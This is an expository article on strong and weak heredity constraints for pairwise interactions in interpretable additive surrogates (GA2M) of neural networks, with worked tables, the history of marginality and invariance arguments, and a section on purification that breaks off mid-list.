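# Heredity constraints on feature interactions in interpretable surrogates of neural networks

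## Surrogates, main effects and interactions

The heredity principle, which comes from the statistics of designed experiments, restricts which interactions a model may contain. It allows a joint effect of two variables only if both variables (strong heredity), or at least one of them (weak heredity), also have an effect of their own in the model. Statisticians devised it for models of noisy data, and it has since spread to machine learning, where explaining a neural network involves a similar selection problem. A network combines its input features in a great many ways, but a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs to explain it, stays readable only if it shows a few of those combinations. Heredity is one proposed rule for choosing which to show.

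Looking inside the network does not make the choice much easier. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (2018), Tsang, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on data from the formula x1·x2 + x3·x4, which contains exactly two interacting pairs. With the usual penalties on large weights, the first hidden layer could keep the two pairs apart, but by the second layer, nearly every unit that had picked up either pair mixed all four features. A surrogate describes the function from inputs to outputs, and the two pairs are a property of that function.

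### Curves and surfaces

Most readable surrogates of this kind start from the generalized additive model, which predicts with a sum of curves, one per feature, and leaves the shape of each curve free. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), traced the gap in accuracy between such models and unrestricted ones to the missing interactions, and proposed adding a small number of two-feature terms. The result is the generalized additive model with interactions, often written GA2M:

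s(x) = μ + Σ h_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here μ is a constant, h_j is the curve for feature j, and f_jk is a surface over features j and k. The first sum runs over a list of chosen features and the second over a list of chosen pairs. In *GAMI-Net*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) build the curves and surfaces from small neural networks. They write the model with both lists explicit, so heredity becomes a condition that ties one list to the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum usually gives log-odds instead of a probability.

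A reader inspects the model as a set of plots. Each curve is a line graph, with the feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the prediction on the vertical axis. Each surface is a heat map, with a feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model, with 46 curves and 10 heat maps, to the risk of dying from pneumonia. The curve for age sits at about −0.25 for patients under fifty and climbs to about 0.35 from the age of 85. To get a patient's score, a doctor can read the contribution from each curve and heat map at that patient's values and add them all to the constant. Nothing else goes into the prediction, so this is a glass-box model, meaning that a person can read its whole computation directly.

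### Main effect and interaction on a small table

*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) describes an interaction that a network learned from bicycle-hire records. On working days demand peaked at 7–9 a.m. and 5–7 p.m., but at weekends those hours were quiet and demand peaked around midday. The table below uses invented figures for the same two features. The network is g, and g(time, day) is the number of hires it predicts.

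| | Weekend (day = 0) | Working day (day = 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midday (time = 0) | 300 | 200 | 250 |
| 8 a.m. (time = 1) | 60 | 400 | 230 |
| Average | 180 | 300 | 240 |

The main effect of a feature is the part of the function that depends on that feature alone, after averaging over the others. Going from midday to 8 a.m. lowers the average from 250 to 230, a main effect of −20. Going from weekend to working day raises it from 180 to 300, a main effect of +120.

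Those averages hide most of what happens in the table. At the weekend, the move from midday to 8 a.m. lowers the prediction by 240; on a working day the same move raises it by 200. If the features merely added up, the two changes would be equal. The gap between them is the second difference:

g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 400 − 60 − 200 + 300 = 440

If a function is the sum of a function of time and a function of day, each term appears in this expression once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the expression equals zero. A nonzero value therefore means that the function contains a pairwise interaction, which is the part of a function of two features that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce.

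The test also works for features with many values. If the second difference vanishes for every choice of two values of x1 and two of x2, then fixing a reference point (c1, c2) gives g(x1, x2) = g(x1, c2) + g(c1, x2) − g(c1, c2), which is a function of x1 plus a function of x2. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) proves the general version, in which one feature changes against all the others together. It also explains why differences suit networks better than derivatives do. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the mixed second derivative is zero almost everywhere even when the features interact strongly. The second difference detects the interaction across the kinks and needs only four evaluations of the network.

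Whether two features interact is not always obvious from a formula. Lou and colleagues give the example log(x1²·x3) + x2·x3, in which only x2 and x3 interact. The first term contains both x1 and x3, but it equals 2·log(x1) + log(x3), which is a sum with no interaction. Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output, since x1 and x3 interact in the product x1²·x3 but not in its logarithm.

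An interaction can also exist without main effects. If the four entries of the table are changed to 0, 1, 1 and 0 (exclusive-or), every row and column averages one half, so both main effects are zero, yet the second difference is −2. Heredity constraints exclude this pure interaction because neither feature has a main effect.

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) extends this decomposition to any number of features. It splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to a single term in all the features. Each term contains only what the lower-order terms cannot express. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the classical form to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding. In the bicycle table, the constant is 240. The time effect is +10 at midday and −10 at 8 a.m., and the day effect is −60 at weekends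 and +60 on working days. The interaction is +110 in two cells and −110 in the other two, a quarter of the second difference. With p features there are 2^p terms, of which a GA2M surrogate keeps the constant, some or all of the main effects and a few of the pairwise interactions. A pairwise surface fitted without constraints can absorb part of its two features' main effects, so many methods add a purification step that moves this part back into the main-effect curves.

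### Replacement or surrogate

People use the same additive model for two different jobs. Caruana and colleagues built theirs to replace a neural network. In the 1990s, an earlier project trained neural networks to predict deaths from pneumonia. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still decided not to use them on patients, because a separate rule-learning system had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers assumed the networks had learned it too. The pattern did exist in the records, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the pattern to decide whom to admit would therefore have been dangerous. The 2015 additive model found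 the same pattern, but represented it as a curve that a doctor can see and delete.

A replacement is judged by how well it predicts the outcome, and it gives no direct evidence of what the networks it replaced had computed. Getting that evidence requires a surrogate, which is trained on the network's outputs instead of the true outcomes. Tan and colleagues trained additive surrogates this way, minimising the squared difference between the surrogate's output and the network's, and then tested whether the surrogates' curves described the network or only the data. In one test, they trained a network on pneumonia records in which some measurements had been grouped into coarse bins, and gave the surrogate the ungrouped measurements. The surrogate's curves still had steps at the edges of the bins. In another test, they fitted surrogates to a large network and a very small one, both trained on the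 same artificial function. The curves for the small network missed details of the function that the network had also missed.

Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, object that surrogates are only approximations and may not be faithful to the original model. They prefer to fit an interpretable model directly to the data. This is a good argument for dropping the network if the interpretable model predicts as well, but it is less useful to someone who has to examine a network already in use.

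### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate describes the network over the whole range of its inputs, as the bicycle and pneumonia surrogates do. A local surrogate explains the output for a single input. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes the usual method for building a local surrogate, which is to choose the simple model that best balances a close match to the network near that input against the model's complexity.

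For text or images, "near" commonly means versions of the input with parts masked. For a review containing the words "not good", the explainer deletes or blanks out random subsets of the words, runs the network on each version, and fits a small model whose features record whether each word is present (1) or masked (0). The two-by-two table still applies: g(1,1) is the output with both "not" and "good" present, g(0,1) is the output with only "not" masked, and the second difference measures how far the pair's joint effect departs from the sum of the two words' separate effects. The features of a local surrogate are therefore parts of one particular input, so a different review has different features.

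Global and local explanations both have drawbacks. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes in the network's behaviour, and recommends flagging the regions where the surrogate is unreliable. Tan and colleagues point out that examining local explanations one by one takes many hours, and that it is unclear whether they can be combined without contradiction.

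### Fidelity, and what makes an interaction spurious

Fidelity is the closeness with which a surrogate reproduces the network's outputs. A common measure is R², which *When stakes are high* (2020) defines for surrogates as

R² = 1 − Σ (s(x_i) − g(x_i))² / Σ (g(x_i) − ḡ)²

where ḡ is the network's average output. It is the share of the variance of the outputs that the surrogate captures. With the four cells of the bicycle table weighted equally, the time effect accounts for 0.6 per cent of the variance, the day effect for 22.8 per cent and the interaction for 76.6 per cent. A surrogate with both curves and no surface would have an R² of 0.23.

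Additive surrogates tend to fit real networks on tabular data better than this. Ferrere and colleagues decomposed the outputs of networks trained on six standard datasets. On three of them, single-feature curves alone reached an R² between 0.88 and 0.94. On the other three, curves and pairwise terms together reached 0.91 to 0.99. But whenever they included pairs, they included all of them, so we can't tell from these figures how few would have been enough.

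A surrogate can have high fidelity to a network without predicting real outcomes accurately. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate matched a network for medical insurance costs with a fidelity score of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. A surrogate may also miss much of what a poor network does and still predict well.

The word "spurious" also means something different for a model of data than for a surrogate. In a model of data, an interaction is spurious if the process that generated the data lacks it. Lou and colleagues' example above shows how this can happen. If x1 and x3 are strongly correlated, x1 and x2 can look like an interacting pair because x1 stands in for x3. In a surrogate, an interaction is spurious if the network lacks it. If the network has itself learned the false pair, a surrogate that includes the pair describes the network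 accurately, even though the process that generated the data lacks that interaction. A surrogate that left the pair out as implausible would hide the mistake from anyone checking the network.

The two kinds of error also require different checks. Showing that an interaction is absent in the world takes more data or an experiment. For a network, one can hold the other features fixed and compute the second difference of its output. A nonzero value proves that the network does not treat the two features additively at that point, although the cause may be an interaction that also involves a third feature.

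### Too many pairs

With p features there are p(p−1)/2 pairs. The 46 features of the pneumonia data give 1,035 pairs, and a thousand features give 499,500. Hu and colleagues note that fitting every pair takes a lot of computation and makes overfitting more likely. For the pneumonia data, it would also produce over a thousand heat maps, which is more than anyone will study.

The standard way to choose pairs is to rank them and keep the top few. Lou and colleagues first fit the curves, then measure how much of the remaining error each pair of features can remove. They cut each feature's range in two, which gives four quadrants much like the bicycle table, and predict a constant in each. They try all the possible cuts to find the one that removes the most error. The pairs that remove the most go into the model. The pneumonia model has ten pairs, a number chosen by testing on held-out data.

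Selecting terms by size can violate strong heredity. Suppose a surrogate for the bicycle table keeps only the terms that account for at least one per cent of the variance. It keeps the interaction surface and the day curve but drops the time curve, and its fidelity is 0.99. The model satisfies weak heredity but not strong heredity, because the interaction is missing one parent. Restoring the time curve, which is nearly flat, fixes this and brings fidelity to 1. Dropping the interaction also fixes it, but leaves only the day curve and reduces fidelity to 0.23.

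## What strong and weak heredity require

Let S1 be the set of features that have a curve in the surrogate, and S2 the set of pairs that have a surface. The two rules are:

- Strong heredity: if (j, k) is in S2, then j and k are both in S1.
- Weak heredity: if (j, k) is in S2, then at least one of j and k is in S1.

Any model that satisfies strong heredity also satisfies weak heredity. Both rules require a pair to have parents, but a feature can have a curve without belonging to any pair, so a purely additive surrogate satisfies both. The bicycle surrogate without a time curve has S1 = {day} and S2 = {(time, day)}, so it satisfies only weak heredity.

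In linear regression, a term is in the model if its coefficient is nonzero. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2012) defines strong and weak heredity in this way, under the names strong and weak hierarchy. A GA2M has curves and surfaces instead of coefficients.

### Marginality, well-formulated models and heredity

Nelder (1977) described the idea in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, before it was called heredity. Nelder considered tables whose rows are indexed by one factor, A, and whose columns are indexed by another, B. He called A and B "marginal" to their interaction, A.B, and noted that the meaning of A.B depends on which terms come before it. In the bicycle table, A is the day and B is the time. On its own, A.B stands for the four cell values. If A is already in the model, A.B stands for the effect of time within each kind of day, which is −240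 at weekends and +200 on working days. It stands for the interaction only if both A and B are already in the model. Nelder held that models with an interaction but no main effects "are of no practical interest".

Peixoto applied a similar requirement to polynomial regression in 1987. Peixoto called models that meet it "hierarchically well-formulated", and Bien and colleagues list this term with marginality and heredity as names for the same kind of restriction.

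Heredity became a search tool in 1992, when Hamada and Wu published *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing*. They worked on experiments that test up to 11 factors in 12 runs. Wu (2018), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, explains that each main effect in such a design has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3 with every two-factor interaction that does not involve it. With 11 factors, each main effect is correlated with 45 interactions. Experimenters had therefore estimated only main effects. Hamada and Wu assumed that few effects matter and that an interaction needs an active parent, which ruled out enough models for them to estimate some interactions as well.

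The terms "strong heredity" and "weak heredity" come from Chipman's *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors* (1994; journal version 1996). Chipman gave each interaction four prior probabilities of being active: one for when neither parent is active, one for when each parent alone is active, and one for when both are. Strong heredity sets the first three to zero, and weak heredity sets only the first to zero. Marginality and well-formulated models correspond to strong heredity, and Hamada and Wu's version to weak heredity. Chipman also proposed relaxed versions, which replace the zeros with a small number such as 0.01 so that overwhelming evidence can override the rule.

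### Sparsity and hierarchical ordering

Hamada and Wu combined heredity with two other principles that are easily confused with it. Effect sparsity is the assumption that only a few effects matter. Hierarchical ordering is the assumption that lower-order effects tend to be larger than higher-order ones. *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* recommends that an analyst who accepts hierarchical ordering look for pairwise interactions before three-way ones. Of the three principles, only heredity links a particular pairwise interaction to the main effects of its own two features.

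The functions below show how the three can come apart. Each has ten independent features, which take the values −1 and +1 equally often.

| Function | Few effects | Main effects larger | Strong heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x1 + 2x2 + x1x2 | yes | yes | yes |
| x1 + x2 + 3x1x2 | yes | no | yes |
| 5x1 + 5x2 + x3x4 | yes | yes | no |
| x1x2 | yes | no | no |
| All ten features with coefficient 2, all 45 pairs with coefficient 1 | no | yes | yes |

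The bicycle table, where the interaction outweighs both main effects, resembles the second row.

*Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) describes heredity as a form of regularization comparable to a sparsity constraint. Both narrow the choice of models, but they limit different things. Bien and colleagues distinguish the number of nonzero coefficients from the number of variables that must be measured to make a prediction. A sparsity constraint limits the first, while strong heredity favours models that keep the second small by reusing variables. For example, a model with six main effects and their 15 pairwise interactions has 21 terms and requires six measurements. A model with no main effects and 21 interactions that share no features has the same number of terms but requires 42 measurements.

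### Adding the parents or dropping the interaction

Suppose a selection procedure finds that the pair (j, k) has a strong interaction, but j and k are both missing from S1. The model violates heredity, and there are two ways to repair it:

- Adding the parents puts the missing features into S1 and leaves S2 as it was. Strong heredity requires both of them, weak heredity only one.
- Dropping the interaction leaves S1 as it was and removes (j, k) from S2.

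Chipman describes a common practice among statisticians of "cleaning up" a selected model by adding the main effects of its interactions or by removing terms that are hard to explain.

Heredity limits which interactions appear only if violations are fixed by dropping the interaction. Adding the missing parent main effects instead makes any model satisfy strong heredity and leaves its pairs unchanged. For example, three features have three main effects and three pairs, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible models. By Chipman's formulas, 45 of these satisfy weak heredity and 18 satisfy strong heredity. The 18 still include all eight possible sets of pairs, because a model with all three main effects may contain any pairs. Heredity therefore excludes some combinations of main effects and interactions without excluding any particular interaction. It does limit interactions indirectly if the surrogate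 has a fixed number of plots, because under strong heredity a pair whose parents are not already in the model takes three plots instead of one.

The order in which a procedure selects terms often decides between the two repairs without anyone having chosen. Many procedures select main effects first and then consider only the pairs among them, which amounts to dropping every other interaction in advance. Hao and Zhang (2014), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, examine a case that the statistician Turlach constructed to defeat such procedures:

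Y = (X1 − 0.5)² + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + noise

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1. As X1 increases, the squared term falls and then rises by the same amount, so X1 has no linear correlation with Y. The first stage can therefore select X1 only by chance. If it doesn't, the second stage never tries the square of X1, which Hao and Zhang treat as an interaction of X1 with itself.

Procedures that select main effects and interactions together tend to add an interaction's parent main effects. In one of Chipman's simulations, only the interaction AB affected the outcome. Under a strong heredity prior, the model with AB and the two inactive main effects, A and B, received a posterior probability of 0.966.

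Statisticians disagree somewhat about whether the added parent terms are worth having. Hao and Zhang recommend including them even though the true process might be 1 + 2·X1·X2, because the two unnecessary coefficients use only two degrees of freedom. Nelder (2000), in *Functional marginality and response-surface fitting*, added the missing parents to models that others had selected for two data sets and found a better fit. Vining, Montgomery and colleagues (2005), in *The Hierarchy Principle in Designed Industrial Experiments*, call the requirement arbitrary for models that are only empirical approximations, and argue that a model without the parents may be no harder to interpret. For a surrogate, including an unnecessary parent does less harm than dropping a strong interaction, because the parent only gives the reader one more plot, possibly a flat one, while dropping the interaction can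 remove most of what the network does with those features.

### How many pairs each rule leaves

Suppose there are 100 features and a first stage has selected six main effects. Without a heredity rule, the number of candidate pairs is

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

Weak heredity allows any pair with at least one selected feature. Each of the six can pair with the 94 unselected features, and the six form 15 pairs among themselves:

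6 × 94 + 15 = 579

The general formula in *High-dimensional Adaptive Minimax Sparse Estimation with Interactions* (2018), r(p − (r + 1)/2) for r selected features out of p, gives the same number. Strong heredity allows only the pairs among the six:

6 × 5 / 2 = 15

Weak heredity keeps about 12 per cent of the 4,950 pairs, and strong heredity keeps 0.3 per cent. These reductions require the analyst to fix the six main effects first and drop every interaction that lacks the required parents. If the analyst adds the missing parents instead, all the pairs remain candidates.

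The counts also depend on the size of S1. Adding a seventh main effect would allow six more pairs under strong heredity and 93 more under weak heredity. If every feature has a curve, as in the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, both rules allow every pair.

### Hard cases

Dropping the interaction from a surrogate for exclusive-or satisfies either rule but leaves only a constant, with a fidelity of zero. Adding the interaction's parents instead keeps the fidelity at 1, but their effects plot as two flat lines. This repair fails if the definition of heredity requires nonzero coefficients, because the added coefficients are exactly zero. Statisticians seldom run into this problem because least-squares estimates from noisy data are almost never exactly zero. It could arise with a network evaluated on a balanced grid, where the outputs have no noise.

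Chipman gives a less artificial example from atmospheric science, where relations of the form Y = A·exp(BC) occur. Taking logarithms gives log Y = log A + BC. Chipman counts BC as an interaction with no parents, and the formula has no separate term for B or C. But if B and C vary independently, averaging BC over C leaves B times the mean of C, so B has a main effect unless C averages zero. Whether an interaction has parents can therefore depend on the definition of a main effect.

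A product can also have just one active parent. Suppose the network computes x1·x2, where x1 is −1 or +1, x2 is 0 or 1, the features are independent, and each feature's values are equally likely. Then x2 switches the effect of x1 on and off. Averaging over x2 leaves x1/2, so x1 has a main effect. Averaging over x1 leaves zero for either value of x2, so x2 has no main effect. Weak heredity allows this interaction, while strong heredity requires the surrogate either to include a flat curve for x2 or to drop the pair.

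Wu reports a real case of this kind from a 12-run experiment on the fatigue life of castings. The original analysis considered only main effects and found that factors F and D mattered. Hamada and Wu's procedure selected F and the interaction FG, but not the main effect of G. Adding FG to the model with F alone raised R² from 0.45 to 0.9, so enforcing strong heredity by dropping FG would bring it back to 0.45.

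The most common difficulty may be that a parent's effect is real but too small for the procedure to select. Hao and Zhang argue that strong heredity is a mild assumption about the true process, because violating it requires a main effect of exactly zero. In a model with two features and three coefficients, the combinations that violate it have zero volume in the three-dimensional space of possible coefficients. This argument applies to the function itself, but S1 contains only the effects that passed a cut-off. In the bicycle table, the surrogate violated strong heredity because a cut-off of one per cent removed the time curve. A cut-off of half a per cent would have kept the curve for the same network. If the analyst enforces strong heredity by dropping interactions, the largest term in the table is kept only if a much smaller term passes the cut-off. The analyst can avoid this by adding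 the missing parent instead.

### Three-way interactions

Under strong heredity, a model with the three-feature interaction ABC must also contain every lower-order term (A, B, C, AB, AC and BC). Weak heredity requires only a chain of terms that leads up to the interaction. JMP's *Effect Heredity* (2023), a help page for statistical software, gives an example in which a model that contains B and BC can include ABC.

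The weak version depends on which terms count as parents. In *Structured Variable Selection and Estimation*, Yuan, Joseph and Zou (2009) give each term a set of parents. Strong heredity requires all of them to be in the model, and weak heredity requires at least one. If ABC's parents are all six lower-order terms, A alone satisfies the weak rule. Chipman counts only the terms one order below as parents, so ABC needs at least one of AB, AC and BC, and that pair needs a parent too. This produces the chain in JMP's example.

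The two repairs also differ more for higher-order interactions. A hundred features form 161,700 triples. If the model contains six main effects and all 15 of their pairs, strong heredity allows 20 of those triples, and fewer if any pair is missing. Adding the parents still excludes no triples, but a single triple can now add three main-effect curves and three pairwise heat maps.

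## The argument from invariance to shifts and rescaling

The zero of many measurement scales is arbitrary, and a well-known defence of strong heredity starts from this fact:

1. The form of a model should not depend on where a variable's zero lies.
2. If a model contains a product of two variables but not their linear terms, its form does depend on where the zeros lie.
3. So a model that contains the product should also contain the linear terms.

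In linear regression, a variable's main effect is its linear term, which is a constant times the variable. To support the first premise, Bien and colleagues quote a textbook by McCullagh and Nelder: "there is usually no reason to postulate a special position for the origin". The word "usually" allows for variables whose zero does have a special position, such as the dose of a drug.

### What a shift does to a product

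The second premise is a matter of algebra. Suppose one analyst's model contains c·x1·x2 and no linear terms. A second analyst measures the same variables from different zeros, as u1 = x1 + a and u2 = x2 + b. Substituting x1 = u1 − a and x2 = u2 − b gives

c·x1·x2 = c·u1·u2 − cb·u1 − ca·u2 + cab

The second analyst needs two linear terms and a constant, as well as a product, to express what the first wrote as a single product. If the second analyst fits only a product, they will get a different surface.

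Nelder gave a geometric version of this argument in 1994, in a passage that Hao and Zhang quote. The surface c·x1·x2 is a saddle centred where both variables are zero. In general there is no reason to expect the centre to be there, and adding linear terms allows it to lie anywhere.

Changing only the unit, for example from kilograms to pounds, multiplies some coefficients by a constant but doesn't add or remove terms. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the unit and also moves the zero. Heathcote and Matzke (2023), in *The Limits of Marginality*, work through an example with an outcome Z that depends on temperature and another variable, X. The first two rows below are theirs. The third also moves the zero of X, by setting X' = X + 1.

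| Scales | Equation | Heredity |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius, X | Z = 160 + 160X + 9C + 9XC | strong |
| Fahrenheit, X | Z = 5F + 5XF | weak only |
| Fahrenheit, X' | Z = 5X'F | neither |

All three equations always give the same value of Z, so whether a polynomial satisfies heredity can depend entirely on where each variable's zero is placed. This algebra applies to product terms, but a flexible GA2M surface can absorb linear terms wherever the zeros lie.

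Peixoto proved the general result for polynomials in 1990. DeLoach's *The Role of Hierarchy in Response Surface Modeling of Wind Tunnel Data* explains that the set of surfaces a polynomial model can fit stays the same under shifts if and only if the model contains all the lower-order terms of each of its terms. Peixoto illustrated this with models that predict January minimum temperatures in North America from latitude and longitude. When Peixoto measured longitude from 91° west, near St. Louis, instead of from Greenwich, the R² of two models that lacked some lower-order terms changed, from 0.776 to 0.919 in one and from 0.921 to 0.124 in the other. The R² of models with all their lower-order terms stayed the same.

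### Weak heredity fails the same test

Weak heredity allows the model b1·x1 + c·x1·x2, in which x2 has no linear term. Substituting x1 = u1 − a gives

b1·u1 + c·u1·x2 − ca·x2 − ab1

Shifting x1 introduces the missing linear term in x2, while shifting x2 only changes the coefficient of x1. The point x1 = 0 is therefore special in this model, because x2 has no effect there.

DeLoach shows how such a point can enter a model unnoticed. In one example, a wind-tunnel test covers angles of attack from −4° to 10° and Mach numbers from 0.70 to 0.96. Engineers commonly recode such variables to run from −1 to 1, which puts the zeros at the middle of the tested ranges, 3° and Mach 0.83. If a selection procedure drops the linear Mach term but keeps the angle term and the interaction, the Mach term returns when the engineer converts the model back to the original units. Dropping it amounted to claiming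 that Mach number has no effect at an angle of exactly 3°, which is special only because it is the middle of the tested range.

Nelder took up the question in a 1998 paper subtitled "how strong is the weak-heredity principle?". By Heathcote and Matzke's account, Nelder showed that a model with a missing parent can make sense if one variable has a special point at which the other has no effect. The example is a drug given with a synergist, a substance that strengthens the drug but does nothing by itself. With X as the dose and C as the amount of synergist, the model is

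Z = a + bX + dXC

When the drug dose X is zero, the synergist C has nothing to act on, so C needs no linear term. Dropping the linear term in X instead, which gives a + cC + dXC, is not justified, because it would mean that the drug has no effect without the synergist. If both variables have special points, the model can include the product without either linear term.

Weak heredity is too permissive in some cases and too strict in others. It allows either parent to be missing, whereas a special point justifies leaving out one particular parent. It also forbids a product without parents even when both variables have special points. To judge whether a model makes sense, the analyst has to know what happens at each variable's zero, not just how many parents the model includes.

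### Variables with a meaningful zero

Doses and counts have a true zero, at which there is none of the quantity. Heathcote and Matzke accept models that omit one or more parents for such variables, if the analyst keeps the original zero. They cite Peixoto, who saw nothing wrong with leaving lower-order terms out of exact laws in physics and chemistry.

Morris, van Smeden and Pham (2023), in *The marginality principle revisited*, give the example of heart rate, which is the number of beats divided by the time spent counting them. If a data set records the rate and the time, an analyst has to multiply them to get the number of beats. A regression that uses the number of beats alone then violates marginality, although it would not if someone had recorded the beats directly.

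But a true zero is not always enough. Leaving out the linear term for x2 assumes that x2 has no effect when x1 is zero, which must also be plausible. Age has a true zero at birth, but blood pressure may still matter for a newborn with pneumonia. Heathcote and Matzke discuss a related difficulty, using an example where people offer a price for ice cream with different amounts of sugar and fat. Both amounts have true zeros, but the price presumably depends on taste, and the corresponding taste scales may have no known zero.

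Standardizing a variable also removes its special zero. If the average dose in the drug example is 10 and the analyst measures dose from that average, as X' = X − 10, the model becomes

Z = (a + 10b) + bX' + 10dC + dX'C

The synergist now has a linear term because it has an effect at the average dose. Bien and colleagues standardize all variables to a mean of zero before they form the products. This common practice makes the zeros depend on the sample. An analyst who wants to leave out a parent because of a special zero has to do so on the original scale.

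### Recodings other than shifts

If a model should not depend on an arbitrary zero, one can ask why it should depend on other arbitrary choices. Lindley raised this in the discussion printed with Nelder's 1977 paper. Suppose two factors each have levels 0 and 1, and the yield is 3 when the second factor is 0 and 5 when it is 1. The second factor has a main effect, and there is no interaction. Now replace the second factor with a new one that is 0 when the original two are equal and 1 when they differ:

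| | New factor = 0 | New factor = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First factor = 0 | 3 | 5 |
| First factor = 1 | 5 | 3 |

Every row and column now averages 4, so the main effect has turned into a pure interaction. Nelder replied that such recodings are mathematically well defined but may make no practical sense. This defence is reasonable when people set or measure the original factors separately, as with the amounts of two fertilisers, but weaker when the choice of variables is arbitrary.

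Morris and colleagues side with Lindley and warn against applying marginality without regard to context. Heathcote and Matzke add that the shift argument does not apply to purely categorical factors, because the analysis uses no numerical values for their levels. Many statisticians still follow the rule. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (2026) acknowledges that the distinction between main effects and interactions can depend on the measurement scale, but applies marginality throughout.

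### What the extra terms cost

The invariance argument does not show whether adding the parent terms improves a model's predictions. The better fit in Nelder's 2000 reanalysis is limited evidence that it does, because adding terms to a least-squares model never worsens its fit to the same data. Adding the parents also made the fit independent of the choice of zeros, and Nelder concluded that selection procedures should search only among models that contain all the parents.

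Vining and colleagues consider the requirement arbitrary for empirical models. They also argue that keeping highly insignificant terms only to preserve hierarchy can increase standard errors and lead to poor predictions. In an earlier textbook, which DeLoach quotes, Montgomery, Peck and Vining call invariance "purely a mathematical nicety" and point out that Newton's law of gravity is not hierarchical.

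DeLoach replies that keeping unnecessary parents usually adds little prediction error. For a least-squares model with p terms, fitted to n data points with noise variance σ², the average variance of the predictions at those points is pσ²/n, so each unnecessary parent adds σ²/n. In one wind-tunnel test, the full model for lift had 55 terms. Removing insignificant terms while keeping every parent left 20, and removing the insignificant parents as well would have left 15. By the formula, the typical prediction error due to noise falls to 60 per cent of the full model's with 20 terms and 52 per cent with 15. Keeping the parents therefore preserves most of the improvement, but the 20-term model's error is still about 15 per cent larger than the 15-term model's, which could matter when data are scarce.

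A defender of hierarchy can also answer that a model may appear better without its parents because of the choice of zeros. Peixoto's second model would have looked excellent with longitude measured from Greenwich, where its R² was 0.921. This answer does not work for Newton's law, because the zeros of mass and distance have a physical meaning. For an empirical model with arbitrary zeros, the answer is a good reason to include the parents unless they noticeably worsen predictions on new data.

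### Which repair the argument supports

Adding the parents and dropping the interaction both produce a model that keeps its form when the features are shifted, the latter because a model with only linear terms also keeps its form. The model with added parents can still produce every surface that the original could, but dropping the interaction removes the only part of the original that does not depend on where the features' zeros are placed. Shifting the features leaves the product's coefficient, c, unchanged. Changing their units can alter its size but cannot make a nonzero coefficient zero.

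Dropping interactions can even violate the first premise of the argument, because whether the final model contains an interaction can depend on the choice of thermometer scale. Suppose an analyst fits all four terms in the temperature example, removes any term whose coefficient is zero, and then enforces strong heredity by dropping interactions that lack a parent. The interaction stays in Celsius but is dropped in Fahrenheit, where X has no linear term.

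Hao and Zhang avoid the problem by redefining important main effects. They count a variable as important if it has a nonzero linear coefficient or takes part in any interaction. This definition gives the same answer for every choice of zeros. It also makes the parents of every important interaction important automatically, so strong heredity in this sense can never exclude an interaction. Hao and Zhang also distinguish marginality, which is guidance about which models to fit, from heredity conditions, which are assumptions about the true process and depend on how the analyst codes the variables.

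Nelder's replies in the 1977 discussion also favour adding the parents. Cox had described strips of paper of equal weight, each cut by eye into ten parts. The parts differ in weight, but every strip has the same total, so the strips have no main effect despite the interaction. Nelder answered that the model should include the strip effect even though it is zero. Preece raised experiments around the summit of a response surface, where main effects may be negligible and interactions large. Nelder would again keep the linear terms, because the summit is not generally a special point on the measurement scale.

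Some of the same authors recommend dropping interactions for reasons other than invariance. DeLoach suggests trying a model without a higher-order term if the term is strongly correlated with others and has an insignificant parent, but warns that removing an important term can seriously damage the fit. In practice, Nelder discounted large high-order interactions that had no large marginal effects, but wrote that "the justification is intuitive and the matter deserves serious study".

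## How the choice of decomposition decides whether an interaction has main effects

Because an unconstrained surface can absorb its features' main effects, a GA2M surrogate can show the same effect as a curve or hide it in a heat map. Suppose a network has two yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1 (logical OR). Three surrogates reproduce it exactly:

| Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 | Surface | Heredity |
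|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 if either feature is 1 | neither |
| x1 | none | 1 if x2 is 1 and x1 is 0 | weak only |
| x1 | x2 | −1 if both features are 1 | strong |

Checking these surrogates for missing curves would only test how they were written down. In the temperature example, the analyst could settle a similar problem by fixing the zeros, but here the answer varies even with the zeros fixed.

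Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how misleading this freedom can be. On balanced inputs, the interactions in logical AND and OR differ only in sign, although they look like two different kinds of interaction. Each function is the sum of a constant, the main effects 0.5(x1 − 0.5) and 0.5(x2 − 0.5), and a multiple of centred exclusive-or, which is +1 when the features differ and −1 when they match. The multiple is −0.25 for AND and 0.25 for OR. Heredity is not well defined until a rule sets which part of the function belongs to the curves.

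### Purification

The rule that Lengerich and colleagues propose is that a surface may keep only what no curve can express. Their algorithm treats the surface as a table of cells, each with a weight for how often inputs fall into it:

1. Compute the weighted average of each row, subtract it from the row, and add it to the curve of the row's feature.
2. Do the same for each column.
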